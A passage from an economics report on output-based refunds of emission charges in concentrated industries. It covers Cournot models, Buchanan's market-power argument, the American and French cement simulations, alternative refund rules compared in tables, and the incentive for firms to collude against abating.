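Suppose the identical duopolists in the earlier example, who face a charge of 4, have both cut their intensity by 2. If one makes a small further cut, its abatement cost per unit of output rises at a rate of 2 per unit of intensity removed. Because it is now cleaner than the average, it also earns a little on each extra unit of output, at a rate of 1, so its cost of producing one more unit rises at a rate of 1. The rival has not changed its intensity, but it is now dirtier than the average and pays a little on each extra unit,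 also at a rate of 1. In the Cournot model, a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own costs as to its competitor's, so these equal cost increases lead the rival to produce less. The price rises, which benefits the cleaner firm on everything it sells.

This makes the further cut worthwhile, up to a point. Fischer shows that identical duopolists abate until the last unit costs 9*t*/16, instead of *t*/2 when they choose everything at once. With a charge of 4, they cut their intensity by 2.25 instead of 2, and emissions are 452 instead of 469. The fixed rebate would bring emissions down to 328, so rivalry recovers only a small part of the reduction lost to the refund. A regulator would need a charge of 7.1 instead of 8 to get an average cut of 4.

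When firms differ in size, Fischer finds that the two-stage game tends to increase abatement by a firm with more than a third of the market and reduce abatement by a firm with less, although she expects the results to be ambiguous in general. A small firm's cleanup barely changes the average emissions intensity, so it raises the firm's own costs but has little effect on its rival's. The emissions intensities of large and small firms should therefore differ somewhat less than the effective charges alone would suggest.

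These results about output come from a narrow model with only two firms, linear demand, a unit cost that does not vary with output, and the same abatement options for both firms. Fischer expects much the same pattern if firms compete on price with similar but not identical products, because her results depend on how the two policies change the cost of one more unit. The formula *t*(1 − *s*) does not depend on any of these assumptions. It follows from the refund rule as long as a firm takes all outputs as given when it decides how clean to be.

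Fischer also keeps the number of firms fixed, and it is harder to guess what a model without this assumption would show. A refund makes an industry more attractive to enter than a plain tax does. New firms would reduce each existing firm's share of the pool and so strengthen the charge. But too many might enter, each with its own plant to pay for. Heimvik mentions Cato's 2010 proposal to combine the refund with a tax on entry for this reason. In a concentrated pool, however, such a tax would keep out firms that could dilute the influence of the large ones.

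### Whether large firms adopt cleaner technology

The analysis so far assumes that firms can choose any emission intensity, at a gradually rising cost. In practice, many decisions are about whether and when to buy a particular piece of equipment. Coria and Mohlin (2017), in *On Refunding of Emission Taxes and Technology Diffusion*, compare how quickly a cleaner technology spreads through an industry under a plain emission tax and under one with an output-based refund. They find that the refund can speed up adoption if firms do not try to influence its size. If firms do try to influence it, adoption may be faster or slower than under the plain tax.

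The duopoly of identical firms shows how both outcomes can arise. Suppose the only way to abate is to buy a filter for a fixed sum, which lowers a firm's intensity from 10 to 6 without adding to the cost of each unit. Under a plain tax of 4, the filter is worth 469 to a firm whose rival has none. If the government refunds the revenue and the firm believes its refund will stay at 40 per unit of output, the filter seems to be worth 754, because the refund keeps the firm's sales up and the filter saves tax on each unit sold. But if the firm realizes that its own filter will reduce the refund, the value drops to 369, which is less than under the plain tax.

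At a tax of 7, the order is reversed. The filter is worth 532 under the plain tax and 652 with the refund, even to a firm that takes its influence into account. A plain tax this high reduces sales so much that the filter has few units to save money on. The refund raises the filter's value by preserving output and lowers it by taking back part of the saving. Which effect is larger depends on the charge and the industry.

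Coria and Mohlin add that any advantage of the refund may not last. As an industry becomes cleaner, it pays less into the pool and the refund shrinks. In the example with a charge of 4, the refund falls from 40 to 24 per unit of output once both firms have the filter, so it does less to keep up output when the next improvement arrives. They conclude that the effect of refunding depends critically on firms' existing technology and on market structure.

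A little evidence from Sweden suggests that firms take such things into account. In *Essays on Environmental Taxation and Climate Policy*, Mohlin (2013) studies how long plants subject to the Swedish nitrogen oxide charge took to adopt different abatement technologies. Plants that paid a higher net charge were more likely to install equipment that cleans the gases after combustion, but not other kinds of equipment. She also finds some indication that market power in the heat and power industry reduced the incentive to invest in post-combustion equipment.

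This is weak support for the theory. Heat and power plants were more likely than most to install such equipment, possibly because public bodies own many of them. Any effect of market power was therefore too weak to make the industry slower than others to install it. A strong effect through the refund was unlikely anyway, because even the largest owner in the pool faced almost nine-tenths of the charge.

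## Whether concentrated industries need an output subsidy

In a competitive market, a refund does harm by keeping output too high. But firms with market power produce too little. The two Cournot firms in the earlier example sell 60 units where many competing sellers would sell 90, so subsidizing their output might help. Whether it does depends on how strong their market power is compared with the damage from their pollution.

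### Two errors that partly cancel

The economist James Buchanan argued in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969) that a charge equal to the full damage belonged only in "situations of competition". Firms that ignore pollution damage produce too much, while firms that hold back output to raise the price produce too little. In a concentrated industry these errors partly cancel, and a charge that corrects only the first can leave society worse off.

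In the earlier example, two Cournot firms make a product for 10 a unit and sell it at a price of 100 minus the total quantity. Suppose that each unit of output causes 10 units of emissions, that each unit of emissions does 4 worth of damage, and that the firms have no way to abate. A unit of output then costs society 50, so the best output is 50, where the price equals that cost. Without any policy the firms sell 60, which is 10 too many. An emission charge of 4 adds 40 to their unit cost and cuts sales to 33.3, which is 16.7 too few. The value of the product to buyers, minus production costs and damage, falls from 1,200 to 1,111. A charge of 1.5 would bring sales to 50 and raise this value to 1,250.

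If each unit of output caused less than 30 in damage, even 60 units would be too few, and the best policy would be a subsidy. The full charge is better than doing nothing only if the damage exceeds 45 per unit.

Menzilcioğlu (2025), in *Taxing Carbon, Not Competition*, recounts how Barnett turned Buchanan's point into a formal model in 1980. Barnett concluded that the best charge on an unregulated monopolist is lower than the damage, and that the gap widens as buyers become less responsive to price. A firm whose customers have few alternatives can raise its price far above its costs, so its output is further below the best level to begin with. Menzilcioğlu derives a similar rule for a tax on each unit of output:

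best tax = damage per unit of output − *P*/*e*.

Here *P* is the price and *e* is the percentage by which a firm's sales would fall if it raised its price by 1%. In the example, the best price is 50 and *e* is 2 for each firm, so the best tax is 40 − 25 = 15 per unit of output. This matches the charge of 1.5 on 10 units of emissions.

The rule has exceptions. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2013) cites a result by Levin that the best charge can exceed the damage if firms are very unequal and the demand curve bends sharply.

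Lowering the charge is a compromise, because a single policy has to address both too much pollution and too little output. Ideally, a government would charge for the full damage from emissions and subsidize output separately. Menzilcioğlu notes that environmental and competition authorities often don't coordinate their policies. A refund based on output lets the environmental regulator both charge for emissions and subsidize output.

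### How much abatement matters

Oates and Strassmann replied to Buchanan in *Effluent Fees and Market Structure* (1984), arguing that the gains from a full pollution charge would probably far exceed any losses from market power. The example shows how they could be right. Suppose now that the firms can lower their emission intensity by *x* at a cost of *x*²/2 per unit of output, as in the previous sections.

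| | No policy | Plain charge of 4 | Plain charge of 2.64 | Refunded charge of 8 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission intensity | 10 | 6 | 7.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Output | 60 | 38.7 | 44.7 | 54.7 | 58 |
| Price | 40 | 61.3 | 55.3 | 45.3 | 42 |
| Emissions | 600 | 232 | 329 | 328 | 348 |
| Gain to society | 0 | 295 | 353 | 476 | 482 |

With abatement, the full charge still cuts output far too much, but each unit is so much cleaner that society gains 295, whereas without abatement it lost 89. Much of the disagreement between Buchanan and his critics is therefore about how cheaply firms can clean up. Menzilcioğlu reports that Baumol and Oates, in their 1988 summary, included the cost of abatement among the factors that determine the best charge on a monopolist, along with the damage and buyers' response to price.

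Oates and Strassmann's reply defends charging polluters in full, but it doesn't show that a refund would be useless. The best plain charge in the example is about 2.64. It reduces emissions to almost the same level as a refunded charge of 8, which is an effective charge of 4 for each firm. The refunded charge gains 123 more because the firms rely on cleaner production and keep selling. In the competitive example, the plain charge was the cheaper way to reach a given level of emissions.

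### When the charge can pay for the subsidy

The refunded charge of 8 comes close to the best outcome, but output is still 3.3 units too low, even though the regulator returns all the money. Gersbach and Requate work out when a charge and refund can reach the best outcome exactly without outside money. For identical Cournot firms, this is possible if the marginal damage from pollution exceeds the marginal distortion from market power.

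The marginal distortion is the gap between what a buyer would pay for another unit and what the firm gains by selling it. In the example, an extra unit lowers the price by 1 on everything the firm sells, so the distortion equals the firm's own output. At the best total output of 58, it is 29 for each of two firms and 5.8 for each of ten. However many firms there are, each unit of output causes 6 units of emissions, which do 24 worth of damage.

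A firm produces the right amount if it pays the damage minus the distortion on each extra unit. With ten firms this is 18.2, so the regulator should keep most of the revenue. With two firms it is −5, so the firms must receive more than they pay. The charge also has to exceed 4 because each firm gets part of it back. The table shows the combination of charge and refund that achieves the best outcome in the example, and what society loses if the regulator refunds nothing or everything. In each case, the charge is high enough to bring emission intensity down to 6.

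| Number of identical firms | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal damage per unit of output | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Marginal distortion | 29 | 19.3 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Charge needed | 8.83 | 5.61 | 4.48 | 4.11 |
| Share of revenue to refund | 109% | 86% | 54% | 26% |
| Loss if nothing is refunded | 187 | 105 | 47 | 14 |
| Loss if everything is refunded | 6 | 6 | 53 | 137 |

In this example, a full refund works well for two or three firms. With five it is about as bad as no refund, and with ten it is far worse than no refund. These numbers depend on the example's demand and costs, but the reason for the pattern is general. The size of a full refund depends on how much the industry pollutes, while the subsidy the industry needs depends on its market power, so the two need not match.

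Gersbach and Requate's condition also shows when the charge raises too little to fund the subsidy. An industry with fewer firms needs a larger subsidy, but the charge raises less revenue as those firms become cleaner. An industry that eliminated its emissions would pay no charge and receive no refund, although its market power would be unchanged.

Their result also requires the firms to be identical. One charge and one refund rate can correct the incentives of identical firms, but not those of firms with unequal pool shares, because these firms face different effective charges.

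#### Equipment that firms buy in advance

A firm that invests in cleaner equipment before setting its output makes three decisions: which equipment to choose, how carefully to run it and how much to sell. The regulator has only two instruments, the size of the charge and the share of the revenue it returns. As the previous section explained, firms may choose equipment partly to influence their rivals' output, so correct incentives for running the equipment and for selling do not guarantee the right investment.

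Gersbach and Requate find that the best outcome is still possible if the refund depends on each firm's share of investment as well as its market share. Their earlier working paper, *Emission Taxes and the Design of Refunding Schemes* (2000), assumed that regulators could not base refunds on investment. It found that refunds based on market share alone could achieve the best outcome if pollution was strictly proportional to output, but only a second-best one if firms also had short-term ways to abate. The published result is more hopeful, but the scheme would be hard to administer because firms would have the same reason to exaggerate their spending as under Norway's fund.

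#### Too many entrants

A subsidy that corrects the output of existing firms can also attract too many new ones. Cato proposes an entry fee to address this problem. Suppose each firm in the example also needs a plant that costs 200 to run, regardless of output. Under a plain charge of 4, the market supports only three firms. Each earns 210 before plant costs, but would earn only 135 if a fourth entered. Under the charge of 5.61 with 86% refunded, each of the three earns 374 before plant costs. A fourth firm could enter and earn 231, enough to cover its plant.

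Society gains nothing from this firm because output was already at the best level. It mostly takes sales from the other three firms, and its plant wastes 200. A fee of 50 would keep it out and leave the original firms profitable.

Entry can also change the best level of a plain charge. Menzilcioğlu describes a group of 1990s models in which firms can enter and leave, and the best charge may be below, equal to or above the damage. A market with too many firms may benefit from a high charge that drives some out, while one with too few may need a low charge. Which case applies depends on the shape of the demand curve, which a regulator would have trouble measuring.

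### Leakage as a second reason

Market power is one argument for subsidizing output. Another is that a subsidy can reduce leakage, which matters most for greenhouse gases because they do the same damage wherever they are emitted. Bernard, Fischer and Fox examined this second argument in *Is there a rationale for output-based rebating of environmental levies?* (2007).

The right subsidy depends on how much foreign production it displaces. Suppose every extra tonne of domestic cement replaces half a tonne of imports, making a tonne of the imported cement emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and each tonne of carbon dioxide does $40 of damage. Each extra domestic tonne then avoids 0.5 × 0.9 × $40 = $18 of damage from foreign emissions, and a subsidy of $18 per tonne would give producers credit for it. If imports did not respond, leakage would not justify a subsidy.

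This argument applies to competitive industries too. The appendix to *Mitigating Emissions Leakage in Incomplete Carbon Markets* poses the problem of finding the best subsidy when domestic and foreign firms all take the price as given. But as with market power, a full refund would be the right size only by coincidence. If domestic plants also emitted 0.9 tonnes per tonne of cement, they would get back $36 per tonne of cement, twice what leakage justifies.

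A more direct remedy is a border tax adjustment, which charges importers for the emissions from making their goods. Fowlie and colleagues call the idea intensely controversial, because it may break world trade rules and provoke retaliation. They also show that a subsidy is an imperfect substitute, because it can restore the right price and total consumption but leave foreign producers with too much of the market. Pollution, market power and untaxed imports are separate problems, so solving all three generally takes three policies.

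### A simulation of American cement

Cement has all three problems. Kilns emit close to a ton of carbon dioxide for each ton of cement, much of it released by the limestone when heated. Cement is cheap and heavy, so most of it travels less than 110 miles, and a region usually has only a few producers. But ships can carry it cheaply, which exposes coastal regions to imports. In 2006, imports supplied 65% of the cement in the Seattle market but none in Dallas or Denver.

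Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan used data from this industry to weigh the arguments for and against a full charge. They circulated a working paper in 2013 and published the final version in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2016. The working paper uses records of American kilns from 1980 to 2006, including 12 plant openings, 51 closures and 144 capacity increases. From these decisions and data on prices and sales, they estimated how buyers respond to prices and what it costs to make cement, expand a plant or open a new one. They modeled 16 regional markets, each with one to five domestic firms.

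In each simulated year, firms decide whether to enter or leave the market and how much capacity to build or scrap. They then compete as in the Cournot model, except that no firm can produce more than its kilns allow. The simulations run for 30 years under four policies that put a price on carbon dioxide:

- **Auctioned permits.** Firms buy a permit for every ton they emit, which in the model is the same as paying a plain charge.
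- **Free permits based on the past.** Each existing firm gets a fixed number of permits a year, but loses them if it closes.
- **Free permits based on output.** Each firm gets permits for every ton it currently produces.
- **Auctioned permits with a border tax.** Importers pay for their emissions as well.

*Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, the economists' summary of their published article in Microeconomic Insights, reports that all four policies make society worse off when the carbon price equals the damage per ton and is below $40. Auctioned permits do worst, with a loss of $18 billion at $30 a ton. Free permits based on past activity slow closures but do not encourage production, and they still cause substantial losses below $60. Permits based on output do considerably better. Both they and the border tax become beneficial above $40, and the border tax is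 better at high carbon prices.

In the working paper, with damage of $55 a ton, auctioned permits lose $14.2 billion, while permits based on output gain $2.9 billion. The published figures differ somewhat.

Much of the harm comes from plants that shrink or close. When the economists held each firm's capacity fixed, a carbon price of $21 had a negligible effect on welfare. When they let firms change capacity, some left the market, the rest faced fewer competitors, and prices rose further. Models that include only existing plants may therefore understate Buchanan's problem.

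#### How far below the damage

The economists also calculated the best carbon price under each policy. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $45 of damage, the best plain charge is only $15 inland and $5 on the coast. Inland markets have little foreign competition, so the $30 gap there must come almost entirely from market power. On the coast, adding a border tax raises the best charge to $25, which suggests that leakage explains about half of the $40 gap. This charge is higher than the inland one because coastal markets are more competitive.

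These results help explain why permits based on output do well. European regulators give cement producers 0.716 permits for each ton of clinker, the kiln's product, and the working paper adopts this figure. At a carbon price of $45, a kiln that emits 0.95 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of clinker pays $42.75 and receives permits worth $32.20. Its net cost is about $10.50 per ton of clinker, which is between the cost under the best coastal charge (about $4.75) and the best inland charge (about $14.25).

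The simulation models a fixed rebate because the figure of 0.716 is set in advance. Its results support subsidizing output in a concentrated industry, but they can't show how much abatement would be lost if the firms shared a refund that depended on their own emissions.

That loss would depend on how widely regulators pooled the refunds. The largest company owned 15.9% of American clinker capacity, so in a national pool it would effectively face about 84% of the charge. If each region had its own pool, the only producer in Minneapolis would effectively face no charge, and two equal producers in Salt Lake City would each face half. The regional markets determine how much subsidy the industry needs, but regulators would do better to share the refund nationally.

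#### What could change the results

Firms in the model can replace old kilns with more efficient ones, but they can't switch fuels or capture carbon dioxide. The economists acknowledge that these limited options for abatement make regulation look more expensive than it would be. They also bring the simulation closer to Buchanan's case, in which firms reduce pollution mainly by producing less, so the simulation's very low charges may not apply to industries with better ways to abate.

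The estimate of how buyers respond to prices is also uncertain. It implies that a 1% price increase reduces cement sales by about 2%, while other cement studies found reductions between 0.16% and 1.2%. In further simulations, a stronger response made the policies look worse at low carbon prices and better at high ones. Leakage could also be smaller than the model assumes if foreign producers met American demand by diverting cement from other customers instead of making more.

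### Newer simulations

Menzilcioğlu extends the analysis to the five most carbon-intensive sectors in the United States, using a climate model of the whole economy. Most publicly traded firms that reported emissions in 2022 charged prices above their marginal costs, so the question is relevant well beyond cement. In the model, a uniform carbon tax that ignores market power is worse than no tax. Taxes that differ between sectors but treat all firms within a sector alike do less harm, but they are still worse than no tax.

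The greatest loss occurs when the government makes the opposite mistake and applies a policy designed for concentrated industries to competitive ones. It may then subsidize output that was already too high, which is a strong reason not to give output subsidies to an industry without good evidence of market power. The losses from the uniform tax are less certain in practice, because the model fixes the number of firms and each firm's emission intensity, so that policy works through output, as in Buchanan's argument.

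Market power can distort the differences between prices as well as the total quantity sold. Chen and Karney (2025), in *Environmental Policy in General Equilibrium under Market Power and Price Discrimination*, study energy companies that charge households more than industrial customers. They find that an emission tax generally has two opposing effects on welfare, one through lower output and the other through the difference between the two prices. In some of their scenarios these effects cancel completely, leaving society with the full benefit of lower emissions. Buchanan's objection may therefore be weaker in the energy sector than a single-price model would imply.

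Other recent work covers investment, which the American cement study could model only in a limited way. Hoarau and Ponssard, in *Imperfect Competition and the Adoption of Clean Technology*, model cement firms that can keep a carbon-intensive technology, which becomes more expensive as the social cost of carbon rises, or make a one-time investment in carbon capture. Schoch (2026), in *Climate Policy, Industry Concentration and Technology Adoption*, finds that market concentration leaves firms with too little incentive to invest in low-carbon technology. A regulator then has conflicting aims, because low output is a reason to set the charge below the damage from emissions and low investment is a reason to set it higher.

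Schoch estimates the balance for French cement. Firms in this model can invest in carbon capture, cleaner fuels and clay that replaces some of the limestone. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does €125 of damage, the best plain charge is €75 when technology is fixed and €100 when firms can invest. The €100 charge is 80% of the damage, compared with a third for inland cement in the American study. The countries and damage figures differ, so abatement may not explain the whole contrast, but the direction is consistent with Oates and Strassmann's reply.

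An output-based refund eases the conflict because it supports production while the charge stays high. It also encourages investment, because a firm that sells more cement saves more by making each tonne cleaner. Schoch's conference slides from June report that a refund increases welfare by about 6.7% compared with the plain charge, while Schoch's draft from May 2026 reports a gain of up to 3.9%. Both versions find a smaller benefit from subsidizing the equipment directly.

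Schoch's rebate is also fixed in advance. In the June results it pays for 0.25 tonnes of emissions per tonne of output, compared with a starting intensity of 0.63. Firms that get below 0.25 receive more than they pay, so the rebate can keep supporting output after the industry is clean, which a refund limited to the charge's revenue can't do. But if most firms got below 0.25, the government would have to find the money elsewhere.

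In a conference discussion of Schoch's *Climate Policy, Industry Concentration and Technology Adoption*, Mu (2026) argues that the model may understate market power because it divides France into only four markets. Some plants have close competitors, while others are almost local monopolies, so the gain from combining a charge with another policy could be larger than Schoch estimates. Mu also notes that coal prices rose at the same time as carbon prices, so some of the investment that the model attributes to the carbon price may have been a response to expensive fuel. If so, firms would react less to a higher charge than Schoch predicts.

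## Refund rules that reduce a large firm's influence

The fixed rebates in the cement simulations leave the full charge in place, while refunding the actual revenue lowers a firm's effective charge to *t*(1 − *s*). Other refund rules can restore some or all of the lost incentive, but each has a drawback.

If the three firms in the earlier pool, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and a charge of 4, have emission intensities of 5, 6 and 8, the largest firm is also the cleanest. The average intensity is 5.9, and an ordinary refund is 23.60 per unit of output. The effective charges are still 2, 2.80 and 3.20.

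### Setting the rebate in advance

If the regulator announces a rebate of 23.60 and sticks to it, every firm faces the full charge of 4. The budget balances only if the regulator has predicted the average intensity correctly. If the large firm cuts its intensity from 5 to 4, revenue falls by 2 per unit of pool output but the rebate does not change, so the government has to cover the difference, about 8% of the original revenue.

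A regulator who has promised that the scheme will break even will want to reset the rebate. Fischer warns that a fixed subsidy "may not seem so fixed over time" when firms know about that target. Suppose the regulator resets the rebate every year to match the previous year's average. If the large firm permanently cuts its intensity by 1, it saves 4 per unit of output every year, but its rebate falls by 2 from the second year on. At a 5% annual discount rate, the effective charge is about 2.10, barely more than under an ordinary refund. With a reset every five years, the effective charge is about 2.43 for a cut made just after a reset.

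Infrequent resets create a worse problem if they depend on a single year's emissions, because the large firm could then gain by polluting more in that year. One extra unit of intensity would cost it 4 per unit of output that year but earn it another 2 in each of the next five years. If the regulator used the average of all five years instead, the extra pollution would earn the firm only 2 in total, less than the 4 it cost.

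A tradable standard, like the American one for lead in gasoline, fixes the rebate without risking a deficit, because the price of credits adjusts until the pool's average meets the standard. But Fischer assumes that no firm can influence this price, which is doubtful when there are only three firms. A firm with most of the spare credits could hold some back to raise the price.

*Output-Based Allocation of Environmental Policy Revenues and Imperfect Competition* (Fischer, 2002) also considers tradable permits that the regulator allocates in proportion to output. If the total number of permits is fixed, a firm that cuts its emissions still receives as many permits as before, so it keeps the full benefit of the cut. Expanding is less rewarding because the same number of permits is spread over more output. At a permit price of 4, an extra unit of output would bring the large firm permits worth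 11.80, half the value of the fixed rebate.

### Charging large firms more

A regulator can also compensate for the refund by charging each firm *t*/(1 − *s*), so that every firm faces an effective charge of *t*. In the example, the rates are 8, 5.71 and 5. With *n* equal firms, the regulator multiplies the charge by *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2 for two firms, 1.25 for five and 1.11 for ten. This adjustment cannot work when one firm receives the whole refund, because that firm gets back everything it pays at any rate.

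When firms differ in size, these rates avoid the uneven abatement that a uniform increase causes. The budget also balances, because the regulator still refunds all the revenue. But the rates are harsh on the large firm. The large firm and the small firm each pay 40 per unit of output and now receive a refund of 38.29, so both lose 1.71 per unit, although the large firm is the cleanest in the pool and the small firm is the dirtiest.

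The reason is easier to see in an equivalent scheme, where the regulator charges every firm a rate of 4 and divides each firm's payments between the other two in proportion to their output. Net payments are the same as with the three different rates. Each firm faces the full charge because it gets none of its own money back. But the large firm's refund comes only from the two smaller firms, while each smaller firm's refund includes a share of the large firm's much larger payments.

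Because the rates depend on pool shares, they also discourage large firms from growing. If the pool makes 100 units and the large firm expands from 50 to 51, its net payment rises by about 14. If the rates stayed the same, it would rise by less than 1. This penalty on growth is a serious drawback in a concentrated industry that already produces too little, and using past shares to set the rates would only delay it.

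Companies would also have a reason to split up on paper. A company with half the pool could divide into two subsidiaries with 25% each and pay a rate of 5.33 instead of 8, while its owner still got half of any extra payment back. The regulator therefore has to add up shares by owner.

### Leaving a firm out of its own average

Economists have long had a way to keep a regulated monopoly from influencing its own benchmark. A monopolist has little reason to cut costs if its regulator sets a price that covers them. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed basing the price on the costs of identical firms instead. *Yardstick competition* (2000), a study from the Dutch economic policy bureau CPB, explains that the regulator creates a "shadow" firm for each real one by averaging the other firms' costs. The firm's price equals the shadow firm's marginal cost, and a separate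 payment covers the other firms' average spending on cost reduction. The firm keeps everything it saves because its own costs affect neither amount.

Shleifer noted that Medicare, the American public health insurance program, already paid hospitals in a very similar way, based on patients' diagnoses. According to *Can Yardstick Competition Reduce Waiting Times?*, the theory now underlies hospital payment throughout the developed world.

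The same idea works for an emission charge. Let *N* be the average intensity of the other firms in the pool, or the others-only average. A firm's net payment is then

*t*(*m* − *N*)*q*.

If the firm lowers *m* by 1, it saves *t* on each unit of output. *N* does not change, so the firm faces the full charge regardless of its share of the pool. The table shows what firms pay under the three rules that use current emissions and output. Negative numbers are net receipts.

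| | Large firm | Middle firm | Small firm | Pool average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool share | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Emission intensity | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.9 |
| Others-only average | 6.8 | 5.86 | 5.38 | |
| **Net payment per unit of output** | | | | |
| Ordinary refund | −3.60 | 0.40 | 8.40 | 0 |
| Firm-specific charges | 1.71 | −4.00 | 1.71 | 0 |
| Others-only average | −7.20 | 0.57 | 10.50 | −1.33 |

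The others-only average leaves each firm out of its own benchmark, which multiplies its net payment by 1/(1 − *s*). This doubles the large firm's receipts but raises the smaller firms' payments by a smaller proportion, so the regulator pays out 1.33 more per unit of pool output than it takes in, or 5.6% of gross charges. If the large firm had an intensity of 8 and the small one 5, the scheme would have a surplus of 1.63. The budget balances if all firms have the same size or the same intensity, and otherwise only by coincidence.

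The regulator could close the gap with a small fee on each unit of output. If it kept adjusting this fee to balance the budget, firms would regain a little influence. The effective charges would be 3.36, 4.30 and 4.34, all much closer to 4 than they would be under an ordinary refund.

#### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can still hurt its rivals by cleaning up, because doing so lowers their rebates. Shleifer's monopolists gain nothing from this because they serve separate markets, but firms that compete for the same customers do gain. In the earlier example, two identical Cournot firms choose their equipment before their output and face a charge of 4. They cut their intensity by 2.25 with an ordinary refund and by 6 with others-only averages, where each firm's benchmark is its rival's intensity. If a unit of emissions does 4 worth of damage, the first cut is too small and the second is too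 large.

The last unit of abatement then costs a firm 6 and saves it only 4 in charges, so its own cost per unit of output rises by 2. But its rival's cost rises by 4, which in the Cournot model is just enough to offset the effect of the firm's own increase. A charge of about 2.67 would bring the cut back to 4, but the regulator would have to know how the firms compete to work this out.

#### Comparing like with like

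The firms also have to be comparable. Shleifer's mechanism can adjust for differences that the regulator can observe, but according to the CPB study, two standard statistical methods for measuring relative efficiency may give different results, which firms could dispute in court. An ordinary refund also rewards firms for lucky circumstances, such as access to a cleaner fuel, but the others-only average makes this reward bigger for a large firm.

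Another difficulty is that yardstick competition encourages investments that only the investing firm can use, rather than those that other firms can copy (Dalen 1998, cited in the CPB study). Suppose a firm develops a burner that lowers its own intensity by 1, and its competitors copy enough of the design to lower theirs by 0.5. This also lowers the firm's benchmark, so the firm saves only 2 per unit of output instead of 4.

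### Adding firms to the pool

Enlarging the pool reduces every firm's influence without changing the refund rule. If other industries joined until the three firms made up a tenth of the pool, their shares would fall to 5%, 3% and 2%, and their effective charges would rise to 3.80, 3.88 and 3.92. According to Fischer, including several industries in Sweden's pool avoided the problems that separate pools might have had.

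The drawback of sharing a refund across very different industries is that they all receive the same subsidy per unit of output. Fischer points out that they face different demand and have different opportunities to get energy from outside the scheme, so the subsidy will suit some better than others. Cleaner newcomers also reduce the refund. In this example, it falls from 23.60 to 9.56 per unit of output if their average intensity is 2.

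The regulator could offset this by paying the original industry 14.04 per unit and charging the newcomers 1.56 per unit. Firms would not regain their influence as long as these amounts stayed fixed. But the budget would no longer balance automatically if one industry grew faster than the other, and every industry would have a reason to lobby over its own adjustment.

### Keeping part of the revenue

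If the regulator returns only a fraction *f* of the revenue, a firm gets back *f* × *s* of any extra charge it pays, and its effective charge is

*t*(1 − *f* × *s*).

Returning half the revenue would raise the effective charges in the example to 3, 3.40 and 3.60, but a firm with half the pool's output would still face only 75% of the full charge. For that firm to face 90%, the regulator could return at most a fifth of the revenue.

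The rest of the money must also leave the pool. If the regulator returned it to the same firms in proportion to their past output, a firm with half of that output would recover half of this money too, and its effective charge would be 2 again.

Halving the refund also reduces the output subsidy, which helps in the earlier Cournot example with five or ten firms but not with two or three. *Emission Taxes and the Design of Refunding Schemes* finds that a refund rule suitable for every industry must be linear in market shares. This excludes a sliding scale that withholds more from large firms than from small ones, which might seem better targeted.

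### Combining three instruments

In *Refunding Emissions Taxes*, Bontems (2018) tries to remove the refund's effect on output while still returning money to the industry. The proposed policy combines a fee on emissions with a tax or subsidy on output and another on abatement spending. If firms are identical and cannot influence prices, this policy can lead to the same output and emissions as a plain charge.

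Suppose each firm sells its product at 10 and can make *q* units at a cost of *q*²/2. Each unit causes one unit of emissions, and removing *x* units of emissions costs *x*²/2. With a plain charge of 4, the firm makes 6 units, removes 4 units of emissions and pays 8 on the remaining 2. It would make the same choices with a fee of 8, a subsidy of 4 per unit of output and a 100% tax on its abatement spending. It would pay 16 in fees and 8 in abatement tax but receive 24 in subsidies, so the government would return all the money.

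The tax on abatement offsets the excessive incentive to abate that the higher fee creates. In other industries, the policy instead combines a low fee, a subsidy for abatement and a tax on output. Which form is needed depends on how abatement spending responds when output and emissions both rise by 1%. If spending rises by more than 1%, abatement has to be taxed. If spending rises by exactly 1%, as in the example with buyers who want 200 − *P* units, no such policy can balance its budget.

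When firms differ, each needs its own output subsidy. Uniform rates can still produce the right totals, but in Bontems's numerical example, the version that benefits the industry shifts production and pollution toward larger firms. The regulator also has to observe abatement spending, which firms have a reason to hide if it is taxed. Bontems leaves industries with market power to future research. If a few large firms knew that the regulator would recalculate the rates to balance the budget, they would regain the influence they have over an ordinary refund.

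### The rules compared

| Rule | Effective charge | Budget | Information needed | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | *t*(1 − *s*) | Balances | Emissions and output | Large firms abate too little |
| Fixed rebate | *t* | Balances only if the forecast is right | Forecast of average intensity | Resets bring the influence back |
| Firm-specific charges | *t* at given shares | Balances | Pool shares by owner | Large firms pay more and lose by growing |
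| Others-only average | *t* | Usually a deficit or surplus | Emissions, output and differences between firms | Firms can gain by raising rivals' costs |
| Wider pool | *t*(1 − *s*) with a smaller *s* | Balances | A common unit of output | One subsidy for industries with different needs |
| Partial refund | *t*(1 − *f* × *s*) | Surplus | Emissions and output | The industry loses money and part of its output subsidy |
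| Three-part policy | Equivalent to *t* for small, identical firms | Balances in most cases | Emissions, output, abatement spending and costs | No results for firms with market power |

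## Laboratory experiments on firms judged against a shared average

This report has so far assumed that each firm decides independently how much to abate. If only a few firms share a refund, they could instead agree not to abate. When the regulator returns all the revenue, their net payments sum to zero however much they pollute, so together they save the whole cost of abatement.

### The gain from staying dirty together

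Suppose two identical firms with fixed outputs face a charge of 4. As before, each starts with an emission intensity of 10, and cutting it by *x* costs *x*²/2 per unit of output. A firm acting alone would cut its intensity by 2 under an ordinary refund, and by 4 under an others-only average or a fixed rebate. The table shows how these cuts change a firm's profit per unit of output, compared with no policy. The fixed rebate is 24, which balances the budget if both firms abate.

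| | Ordinary refund | Others-only average | Fixed rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms abate | −2 | −8 | −8 |
| Neither firm abates | 0 | 0 | −16 |
| Only this firm abates | +2 | +8 | −8 |
| Only the other firm abates | −4 | −16 | −16 |

Under an ordinary refund, two firms face a prisoner's dilemma because each earns more by abating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither abates than if both do. The others-only average creates the same dilemma with amounts four times as large. The two firms can keep each other's benchmarks high by not abating. With a fixed rebate, a firm that stops abating loses 8 whatever its rival does, so the firms gain nothing by agreeing not to abate.

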